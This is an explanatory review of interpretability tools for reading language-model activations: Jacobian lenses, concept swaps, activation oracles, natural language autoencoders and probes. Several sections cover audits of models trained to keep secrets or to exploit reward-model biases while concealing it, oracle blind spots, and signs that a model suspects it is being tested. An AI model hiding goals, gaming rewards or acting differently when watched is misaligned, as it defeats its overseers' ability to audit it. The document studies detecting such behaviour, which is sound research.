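### Silent arithmetic and the noisy first third

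The lens can show words that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out $3^2 - 2$. When they read the activation in the middle of "crookedly", the lens first showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven" in later layers. In the last few layers it showed "edly", the next piece of text. Without the instruction, the target concepts almost never appeared.

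A longer calculation gave a similar result in Claude Opus 4.5. For $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the value 21 ranked first in the readout at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching activations confirmed that these were the depths where the intermediate values affected the answer. A researcher might have found the same sequence with three separate probes, but only after guessing that the model computes 21 and 42.

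In roughly the first third of the layers, readouts were mostly noise. This could mean that the early layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or that the lens can't read what they hold. Yan and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from treating later layers as linear and from assuming Gaussian activations were largest for early layers and shrank towards the output. Averaging over every position may also blur the readout. When Yan and colleagues used only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest influence, the lens was significantly better at finding intermediate concepts.

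*U-Space* (2026), which uses the Jacobian lens to study uncertainty, tested a variant designed to read earlier layers more cleanly, but it did no better in the early layers on that task.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also ran a test that didn't rely on the lens. They replaced the input embedding of a country with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as they changed the mixture. From about layer 38, the activation stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. So the model's processing changes at about the depth where the readouts become meaningful. But the test can't rule out content in earlier layers that a better lens would reveal.

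### Swapping one word for another inside a layer

A word in a readout could be a by-product, just like a property that a probe decodes. The researchers therefore exchanged words inside the model. Let $V$ have the lens vectors for two words as its columns. The activation's coordinates along them are $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The edit is

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

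where $\sigma$ swaps the two coordinates. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the edited one contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". Everything perpendicular to the two vectors stays the same.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed Sonnet's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unstated intermediate concept produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" vector worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8".

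The next experiment tested whether lens vectors are special or whether any direction for a concept would work as well. The team asked the model to tell them about a concept, recorded the activation before its reply and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting concept vector into the closest positively weighted sum of 16 lens vectors and the remainder. They call the set of activations that such a sum of a few lens vectors can reproduce the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space to a theory of conscious access in humans but leaves open whether Claude is conscious.

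To test the parts, they asked Sonnet to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They counted a swap as successful if the new item entered Sonnet's five most likely answers.

| What the researchers swapped | Median share of the concept vector's variance | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | Not applicable | 88% |
| Part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 6–7% | 59% |
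| The rest of the concept vector | About 93% | 5% |

When they also held the relevant lens coordinates at their normal values, the small effect of the rest fell to zero. That effect had apparently come from later layers rewriting the concept into the J-space.

The researchers rescaled every edit to the same size, so the table compares only their directions. It doesn't show that the J-space part has this much effect at its natural size, which is much smaller. The result also follows partly from how the lens works, because its vectors are directions that make the model say particular words, and the task was to say a word.

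The two-step questions are a harder test because the swapped concept isn't the answer. For each hidden intermediate concept, such as China, the team built a simple linear probe by taking the average activation over prompts that imply the concept and subtracting the average over all the intermediate concepts. The J-space part of the probe's direction typically explained only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance. Swapping that part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 cases, and swapping the rest did so in 28%. When the team held the relevant lens coordinates at their normal values, swapping the rest changed the answer as predicted in 6% of cases.

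A probe direction built from class averages can identify a concept correctly even though most of the direction has little effect on the model's answer. This may help explain why some accurate probes are poor guides to where and how to intervene.

The swaps were less reliable in a broader test. The team replaced one country, month, animal or number with another across 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital or language. They got the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Sonnet may do arithmetic on small numbers outside the J-space, or the representation it uses for arithmetic may not line up with the vector for the number's name. The second possibility would be consistent with research showing that other models represent numbers along circles and curves.

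### Using the past tense without naming it

A model can use a grammatical property without the property's name appearing in the readout. The team gave Sonnet the same short passage twice, once after asking it to predict the next word and once after asking it to name a property of the text. Since the passage was identical, any difference in the readout over it had to come from the question.

In one case, the passage called for an adjective. When the model had to predict the next word, it produced the adjective "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared among the top words of the readout. When it had to name the part of speech, words for "adjective" appeared in the readout at three positions in the passage. Similarly, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense without "past" appearing in the readout, but "past" did appear when the model was asked when the events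 took place. Examples with British or American spelling, formality, grammatical number and tone showed the same pattern. These are illustrations and not a large test, but in every one the model's next word fit the property under both questions.

A linear probe for tense would probably succeed in both conditions, since Li and Subramani could read inflection at every depth of current language models. Its accuracy would therefore not reveal the difference that the lens shows, which is that in one condition the model only uses tense to choose a verb, while in the other it also has the category "past" in a form it can name. Because the probe is trained with the label "past", its success does not show that the model itself has sorted the text into that category.

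The lens can also make the opposite error and miss information the model uses. A researcher who relied on it alone might conclude that Sonnet ignores tense when predicting the next word, which is clearly false. For grammar, a probe followed by an intervention probably works better, as in the experiments that removed part-of-speech information from BERT. Grammatical categories usefully describe what a model needs to predict text, even if the model doesn't represent them by name.

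Prompt wording could also affect probing studies. If researchers collect activations while asking a model which tense a sentence is in, they may train a probe on a direction that is missing when the model reads or writes. They could check by training the probe on activations from the naming question and testing it on activations from the next-word question. If its accuracy fell sharply, the naming question would have created part of what the probe found.

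Even when a word appears in the readout, the model may not be using it for the current task. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues showed Sonnet eight passages, each in a language that the text never named, and swapped the language's lens vector for another's. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" on a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was in the readout for all of these tasks, but only some of the answers depended on it. The model also used character counts to decide where to break lines without the counts appearing in the readout, though they did appear once a question required them.

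Researchers therefore need to test lens readings with interventions too, and on several tasks. Intervening on the author question alone would have suggested that the model relies on this representation of Spanish in general.

### How much of next-word prediction the lens covers

Much of next-word prediction seems to happen outside the J-space. The team removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every position over a band of layers. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and judging whether a sentence is grammatical barely changed. In ordinary text, the removal disturbed most next-word predictions much less than it disturbed answers to the two-step questions.

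The predictions that did change often depended on something the model had to infer from the wider context, such as the topic of a medical paper or the nationality of a botanist. Without the lens vectors, the model still wrote a plausible but more generic next word.

The experiment somewhat overstates how little ordinary prediction needs the J-space, because the researchers deliberately kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next words to avoid deleting the answer. Even so, the results suggest that the lens is best at showing content the model combines in several steps or can report, and is much less informative about routine prediction.

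The J-space is also a small part of each activation. In the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors were typically active at once, and they explained at most 10% more of the variance than the same number of random directions. The swaps showed that variance is a poor measure of importance, but the rest of the activation matters too. The sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space mostly represented syntax and similar low-level properties, which a model needs to write grammatical text.

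### Concepts without a token and averages without a context

The lens can only show a concept whole if it has a single token. It splits "prompt injection" into "prompt" and "injection", and shows "photosynthesis" at best as "phot". A reader has to recognise that the pieces belong together. The readout is also an unordered list, so if it contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", we can't tell whether the model has connected the number to the spider.

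To get around the single-token limit, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried what they call a template lens. They chose about 12,700 common words and had Claude write passages that ended just before each word would appear. For each word, they then computed the direction that best separates its activations from those for all the other words. In effect, this is a linear probe with a label such as "about to say photosynthesis". It worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens became much worse as words got longer. But as with other linear probes, someone has to choose what to look for in advance, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips the intermediate steps and shows the final answer.

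A researcher's expectations can still influence how they interpret the list of words from the ordinary Jacobian lens. The team examined a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit biases in the reward models used to train it. On ordinary prompts, including "What is 17 times 23?", the words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the top 25 of the readout. They never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden goal, and neither appeared with the logit lens. Unlike a probe for the hidden goal, the Jacobian lens didn't need labelled examples of it. But the team already knew the goal when they chose which words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to notice two odd words among more ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant".

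Averaging over contexts causes a different kind of error. Return to the cat and dog example, but suppose the remaining layers rotate the activation in half of all texts and leave it alone in the other half. The average Jacobian is then

$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the activation $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0.5, 0.5)$. The lens gives "cat" and "dog" the same score, although the model's answer is clear in every single text. Real layers can behave like this whenever attention or a feed-forward block treats the same direction differently depending on the context. The lens is therefore most informative about concepts that later layers handle in a similar way everywhere. Some readouts made no sense to the researchers, and they couldn't tell whether these came from noise in the averaging, from concepts without a single-token name, or from real content that they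 failed to recognise.

*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) argues on geometric grounds that a lens's readout depends partly on how the model behaves away from the activations that real data produce, so the readout can change while the model's outputs stay the same. In the models the researchers tested, the part of the lens that reflects this behavior also carried much of its useful information, so they can't fix the problem by removing that part.

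## Describing activations in sentences: activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

A sentence could show how the separate words in a lens's readout relate to each other. Several teams have therefore trained language models to take an activation as part of their input and describe it in ordinary text. The description is not limited to a set of labels or a list of tokens. But a language model also has its own knowledge and writing habits, so it is hard to tell which parts of the description came from the activation. This is an extreme form of an old worry about probes, that a powerful one may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activation.

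Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders build on two methods from 2024, which Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Patchscopes, by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, needs no training if the same model produces and interprets the activation. A researcher runs the model on a text, copies the activation at the last token, and uses it to replace the activation of a placeholder in a second prompt, such as one that asks for the name of a city. The model then continues the second prompt as if the copied activation belonged there. LatentQA, by Pan and colleagues, adds training. The researchers gave a model a hidden instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model to answer questions about those activations, such as what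 tone the assistant takes.

### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended LatentQA to a wider range of training tasks. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study that answers questions about that model's activations. Its prompt gives the number of the layer, a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and then the question itself, for example "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation $v$ to the vector $h$ at its placeholder:

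$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The fraction has length one, so the added vector is always as long as the one already there. If $h$ has length 10 and $v$ has length 200, the added vector has length 10 and points in the direction of $v$. One oracle can therefore handle activations from layers with very different typical sizes, but the rescaling removes information about how large each activation was.

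The training activations came from 25%, 50% and 75% of the model's depth, and the main tests used the middle layer. Karvonen and colleagues trained on about a million examples of three kinds:

- **Hidden instructions.** The oracle answers questions from the LatentQA data about the instructions a model is following.
- **Classification.** The oracle answers yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing datasets, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true.
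- **Context prediction.** The oracle receives the activations of up to 20 neighbouring tokens and has to write up to 20 of the tokens that came just before or after them. This task accounts for about 600,000 examples and needs no labels, so any text will do.

The other two tasks do rely on labels. But after training, a researcher can ask about a property that none of the examples covered, whereas a probe would need a new labelled dataset.

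To test this, the researchers used models trained to keep a secret, although every activation in the oracle's own training came from an ordinary model. Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B gave users hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but avoided writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a version of Llama 3.3 70B that followed coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. The oracle also outperformed earlier methods at identifying which gender a model assumed its user to be. In a fourth test, the oracle received the difference between activations before and after fine-tuning on data such as risky financial advice, and did about as well as a method that needed tuning for the task.

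However, in some of the secret-keeping tests, making the model continue from a phrase such as "The secret is" worked as well as the oracle or better, without any interpretability tools. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that their oracles often answer wrongly because they were not trained to express doubt.

### Oracles compared with probes

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained oracles on narrow tasks about a model's written reasoning. The oracles consistently matched linear probes on those tasks but never significantly outperformed them, even though an oracle has billions of parameters and can combine its inputs nonlinearly, and so might be expected to get more out of an activation.

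This would make sense if the answers were already linearly decodable, as Saurez and colleagues would expect in a transformer. It could also mean that the oracles never learned to extract what a linear probe misses. Either way, the case for oracles rests on their flexibility rather than their accuracy for a known label, since the same oracle can answer an open question, such as why a model is about to change its answer.

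Open questions also expose weaknesses in oracles. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026) reports that about half of an oracle's answers about a model's reasoning were vague enough to fit almost any problem. More specific answers could be badly wrong. For example, while the model worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle described it as considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

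Bauer and colleagues reduced both problems, mainly with better training questions. They had a separate language model split a piece of the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the activations from that part. They also recommend asking the oracle several times. On the secret-word task, an oracle's single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Among cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but these were only about a fifth of all cases.

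### A blind spot for the secret word

Agreement between answers doesn't help if the oracle has learned never to mention something. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training can cause this. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book"). They trained an oracle on the activations of each version, expecting it to specialize in that version's hidden word. For comparison, they trained another oracle on the original model. The table shows how often each oracle named the hidden word when the models had learned to give helpful hints, averaged over several kinds of reply, including replies on unrelated topics.

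| Activations used to train the oracle | Exact word (%) | Exact word or a close associate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94 | 99 |
| A model hiding a different word | 71 | 86 |
| The model under test, or one hiding the same word | 35 | 51 |

An oracle's blind spot was the word hidden by the model it was trained on. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "moon" a high probability and "leaf" a low one, and the oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse. This is probably because every training activation carried some trace of the hidden word but the correct answers hardly ever involved it, so the best strategy was to ignore the trace. All the oracles did worse on models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

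Linear probes on a late layer of the oracles could still identify the hidden word far more often than the 20% expected from guessing. Undoing the fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 also made the oracles more likely to name the word. So the word seems to have been decodable from the oracles' activations but not used in their answers. However, each hidden word came with its own fine-tuned models, so the probes might have been identifying the model instead of the word.

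An auditor can avoid this blind spot by training the oracle on a version of the model from before it acquired the secret, but only if such a version exists and the auditor knows which one it is.

### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

An oracle still depends on somebody thinking of the right question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the target model:

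- The **verbalizer** receives an activation $h$ in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$ of up to a few hundred words.
- The **reconstructor** receives only the description. It consists of the target's layers up to the one that $h$ came from, followed by a learned linear map with an offset, and it outputs an estimate of $h$.

Training tries to make the estimate as close as possible to the original:

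$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right],$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. A sparse autoencoder has the same goal, but it passes the activation through a list of feature values instead of a text.

Each training step begins with a batch of activations from ordinary text. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor turns every description back into a vector. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like those that led to smaller reconstruction errors than others of the same activation. In the same step, the reconstructor learns by regression to map each description closer to the true activation. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far from how it wrote at the start of training.

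The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is one minus the reconstruction error divided by the variance. The $R^2$ score for recovering a layer's input in image classifiers uses the same formula. Always guessing the average activation gives an FVE of 0. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from that average and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

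This main training uses no labels, because the correct answer is the activation itself. This partly answers the second premise, that the labels come from the researcher. But a verbalizer that has never been given a middle-layer activation writes nonsense at first, so the researchers first trained both models on written summaries. To make the summaries, they cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

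The summaries still shape the verbalizer's output, which keeps their short paragraphs and topic headings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the warm-up introduces "unknown biases". Opus 4.5 saw the text but not the activation, so the verbalizer was first trained to report what an intelligent reader would guess the model was thinking about. Reinforcement learning can correct such a guess only where the correction helps the reconstructor. Information that the model uses but that has no natural place in the summaries may never appear in the descriptions.

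### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

To test whether the descriptions capture something the model uses, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It usually ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the description mentioned a rabbit several times.

They rewrote the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor converted both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference $\Delta$ to the model's residual stream at the line break:

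$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\, \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

With a strong enough edit ($\alpha$ of at least 0.5), the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Steering succeeded in only about half of the trials, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, where the researchers could choose a layer that earlier work had linked to planning the rhyme.

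The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the output. It is weaker evidence that the original description was true, because $\Delta$ depends only on the two texts and the reconstructor, and a researcher could have written both texts by hand. Adding a "mouse" direction might also make the model write "mouse" in many contexts, whether or not it had planned a rhyme.

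A second experiment avoids that last problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a line of code in the prompt promised a reward for even ones, and the model usually wrote an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token and steered with the difference. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did, even though the edit didn't name a number or tell the model to choose an odd one. But the setting was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the model's original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

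### What the descriptions found in audits

Stronger evidence comes from a case where descriptions led to a discovery that others could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply and before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. Across five such conversations, the descriptions often referred to the language of the eventual reply and almost never to other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that the training data contained foreign-language conversations in which someone had translated only the user's side into English, and they found such examples when they searched it.

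Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test in which automated auditors had to work out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. Its developers had trained it to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Auditors without access to the training data found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions. Without the descriptions, they found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The descriptions mainly helped auditors connect a quirk to its cause, and didn't help them find many more of the individual quirks.

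The verbalizer in this contest began as a copy of the model under investigation, which had been trained on a made-up research paper about the biases. Its descriptions might therefore have drawn on information about the paper stored in its own weights instead of on the activation. Pure recall is less likely because a verbalizer trained on a later layer, which started from the same weights, described specific biases and not the general idea of exploiting reward models. The source of a description hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to find the motive, but anyone who wants to know what a layer contains needs to know whether the description came from the activation.

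Anthropic has also used the method to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The descriptions contained such signs for 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, and for less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can check a model's suspicions directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect them. The signs stayed equally common or became rarer when they made the test questions more realistic, and became more common when they steered the model towards a representation of being tested. They caution that the percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects anything. In a simulated blackmail scenario, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than the model's written reasoning did.

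### Invented details

The descriptions often contain details that are plainly false. The one for the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, a description named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the claims that descriptions made about their source texts, and found three patterns:

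- Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. Most false claims were at least related to the topic.
- Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.
- Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether any single claim was true.

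The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. A text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. If the verbalizer wrote "ant" for every activation about spiders and "spider" for every activation about ants, the reconstructor could learn the swap, and the loss would be as low as with the correct words.

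The warm-up makes such a complete swap unlikely, because both models start with the ordinary meanings of words. Small errors are more likely. If a text is about one Korean king and the description names another, the reconstructed activation may still be almost right. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which is good evidence that the verbalizer's choice of wording doesn't carry hidden information. But it doesn't show that the descriptions are true, because a description that says "ant" when it should say "spider" is still wrong after it is translated.

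These checks compare descriptions with the source text. Claims about the model's reasoning are more interesting, but there is usually nothing to compare them with. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore recommends judging each claim separately instead of treating good reconstruction as proof of the whole description.

### Reading an activation or guessing from the text

A true description can also be uninformative, because the decoder may recover the original text from the activation and then infer its answer from that text alone. Oracles are likely to use this shortcut because context prediction trains them to recover nearby text. The simplest control is a text-only baseline, which gives a language model the text and the question but no activation.

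Li and colleagues compared two of these methods with a model given only the text, using questions about six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, LatentQA answered 64% of the questions correctly, Patchscopes 38%, and the same model with only the text 64%. With Ministral 8B, the figures were 61%, 27% and 68%. These questions had served as evidence that the methods work, but answering them evidently doesn't require an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five of their main tests, which they use only to compare autoencoders.

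The decoder can also answer correctly from its own knowledge. To separate this from the target's knowledge, Li and colleagues taught the target model facts about invented people that the decoder had never encountered. When both the people and their attributes were made up, Patchscopes and LatentQA scored zero on all six attributes. When the researchers instead taught the facts only to the decoder, LatentQA answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been correct by chance, but the decoder was clearly using its own knowledge.

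*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes another control that keeps the text the same but changes the model's state. The researchers gave a model either a complete maths problem or one that lacked a necessary number. They forced it to write the same neutral words in both cases, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle only the activations over those words. These activations should differ, because attention gives them access to the whole problem. But when asked whether information was missing, the oracle gave the same answer for both problems in 53 of 54 pairs. The improved oracles of Bauer and colleagues did considerably better on a similar test.

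The secret-word experiments are the best evidence that oracles read activations, because the word was not in the prompt and an oracle trained on the original model could not have learned which word a given version had been trained to hide. But these experiments may make reading activations look easier than it is. The same critical study found that oracles are very good at detecting a concept added to the activations as a faint constant vector, and fine-tuning a model on a single secret may leave a similar trace. Concepts that an ordinary model represents only briefly could be much harder to read.

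Reliable descriptions of the same activation should also overlap, but in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), those from an oracle and a natural language autoencoder shared only a minority of their concepts. This means that neither description was complete, but it doesn't show that either was wrong, since they may have covered different parts of the content.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found a case in which descriptions clearly beat a text-only baseline. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. The stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so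 the text did contain the information. The descriptions apparently brought out something that Qwen had worked out but couldn't report when asked. A fairer baseline might be a copy of Qwen trained on the text for as long as the verbalizer was trained on activations.

Lower reconstruction error did not always make the descriptions more useful. Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing the period of a book or a plausible method for solving a maths problem. The training rewards whatever helps to rebuild the activation, which may not be what an auditor wants to know. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague, presumably because vague claims are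 seldom false.

Like a successful probe, a description can also be accurate without showing what the model uses. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests this more directly by checking whether methods can predict if a particular change to a prompt would alter how often a model behaves in a certain way. Bazzani and Mossing made each change and measured the rate of the behavior, counting a claimed effect as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved by at most 15. They report that several activation-based methods, including natural language autoencoders, predicted these effects no better than a baseline that read only the transcript.

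## Two direct comparisons of probes, lenses and oracles

Most researchers have tested probes, lenses and oracles on different models and tasks, which makes the methods hard to compare. Two studies from November 2026 applied more than one of these methods to the same activations. One used a lens to decide where to probe two models as they planned routes through a grid. The other used all three methods to predict whether a model would signal that it had recognised a test.

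### Using a lens to decide where to probe

A model that reasons in writing before it answers may produce thousands of tokens, each with an activation at every layer. To probe it, researchers must either guess a layer and a token position or train a probe on every combination. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues looked for a way to choose the layer and position without labels in *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026). They used a task from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which the model reads a map showing walls, open squares, its own position and a goal, reasons about the route, and answers UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT. They studied two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

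For each model, the researchers compiled a list $V$ of several hundred tokens to do with direction, including "left", arrows and translations such as "derecha". They then applied the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into the words it tends to make the model output. The "loudness" of an activation $h$ at layer $\ell$ is the log of the total probability that the lens gives to the list:

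$$\text{loudness}(h) = \log \sum_{v \in V} p^{\text{Jacobian}}_\ell(v \mid h).$$

If the lens gives all the direction words together a probability of 10%, the loudness is about −2.3. At 90%, it is about −0.1.

Average loudness was highest at layer 15 in GPT-OSS-20B and, among the nine layers with a lens, at layer 27 in Qwen. At each model's loudest layer, the researchers picked the 20 loudest positions in each piece of reasoning (60 for Qwen, whose reasoning is much longer). They trained some probes to predict the model's next move from these positions and others from random positions. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for the four moves, so always answering "DOWN" scores 25%.

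| Method and positions | GPT-OSS-20B, layer 15 (%) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, layer 27 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens alone, loud | 26.6 | 33.2 |
| Linear probe, loud | 80.0 | 50.6 |
| Probe with one hidden layer, loud | 85.7 | 62.6 |
| Linear probe, random | 65.6 | 34.5 |
| Probe with one hidden layer, random | 71.6 | 39.5 |

Loud positions were easier to decode than random ones at every layer, by 12 to 16 points in GPT-OSS-20B and by up to 25 in Qwen. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on random positions still scored higher on loud positions (75.1%) than on other random ones (65.5%), so the gap was not just a result of training on loud positions. Training on loud positions raised the score on loud positions to 80.0% but lowered the score on random ones to about 61%. Loudness therefore seems more useful for deciding where to apply a probe than where to train it.

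Reading the loudest position in each sentence also worked better than a common rule of thumb, which is to read the punctuation at the end. With one position kept per sentence in GPT-OSS-20B, the linear probe trained on random positions scored 57.0% on the loudest positions and 51.8% on the punctuation.

Loudness helped less with choosing a layer. Accuracy in GPT-OSS-20B hardly changed between layers 11 and 20 and was highest at layer 17, where the linear probe reached 81.8%. Dimofte and colleagues acknowledge that, for this signal, using loudness does not clearly improve on picking a middle layer.

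### Why the lens alone was close to chance

The lens found the right positions but was almost useless for naming the move. This is possible because loudness is the sum of the probabilities of all the direction words. Suppose the lens gives "DOWN" 50%, "LEFT" 20%, and "UP" and "RIGHT" 10% each. The total is 90%, so the position is very loud. But if the lens gives roughly the same percentages at every loud position, it will always predict "DOWN" and score 25%.

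Something like this happened in GPT-OSS-20B, where the lens ranked "DOWN" first among the four moves at 73% to 88% of positions in layers 11 to 16. A linear probe learns to correct for a constant preference like this because training adjusts a separate offset for each label. Subtracting each word's average score from the lens's readout would be a simple way to measure how much of the gap comes from this preference. The lens did best in the late layers, but reached only 43% there in GPT-OSS-20B and 35% in Qwen. For a known question with labelled examples, the probe extracted far more than the lens.

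The researchers also measured the loudness of words for the grid's contents, such as "wall", to check that loudness doesn't just mark positions that are informative about everything. The loudness of these grid words was almost uncorrelated with that of direction words, and the direction probes were not consistently more accurate where grid words were loud.

To check whether loud positions are simply the places where the model writes "left" or "down", the researchers removed every direction word, along with the two tokens on either side. Accuracy still rose with loudness. However, many of the loudest remaining positions were commas, brackets and numbers in passages such as "(1,7)->(2,7)", which already imply a move one row down. A probe there may be reading the move from nearby text rather than a plan the model has yet to write. A text-only baseline, like those used to test activation oracles,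 would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Labels from the model and labels from the grid

The labels for the next move came from the models themselves. At each position, the researchers cut off the reasoning, made the model answer immediately and recorded its move, which they call the model's "local belief". The study is about what the model is about to do, so a label can be correct even when the move is a mistake.

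But the model processes several more tokens before it gives the forced answer, and attention lets it draw on everything it has written so far, so the label may depend on information that the probed activation doesn't contain. Forcing an answer could also make the model decide when it hadn't yet done so. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forced answers with probes on multiple-choice questions. Linear probes on single tokens were near chance at predicting a model's final answer, while probes that could combine many tokens succeeded. A failed probe at one position is therefore weak evidence that the model has no answer yet.

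Dimofte and colleagues also tested whether a probe could tell if the goal lies to the left or right of the agent. This label comes from the grid, not the model's output, and it can disagree with the forced answer. If the goal is to the right but a wall is in the way, a model planning a detour may answer "LEFT". In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe for the side of the goal was 60% accurate in the quietest tenth of positions and 91% in the loudest, where guessing would give 50%. So loudness predicts more than how easily a probe can anticipate a forced answer.

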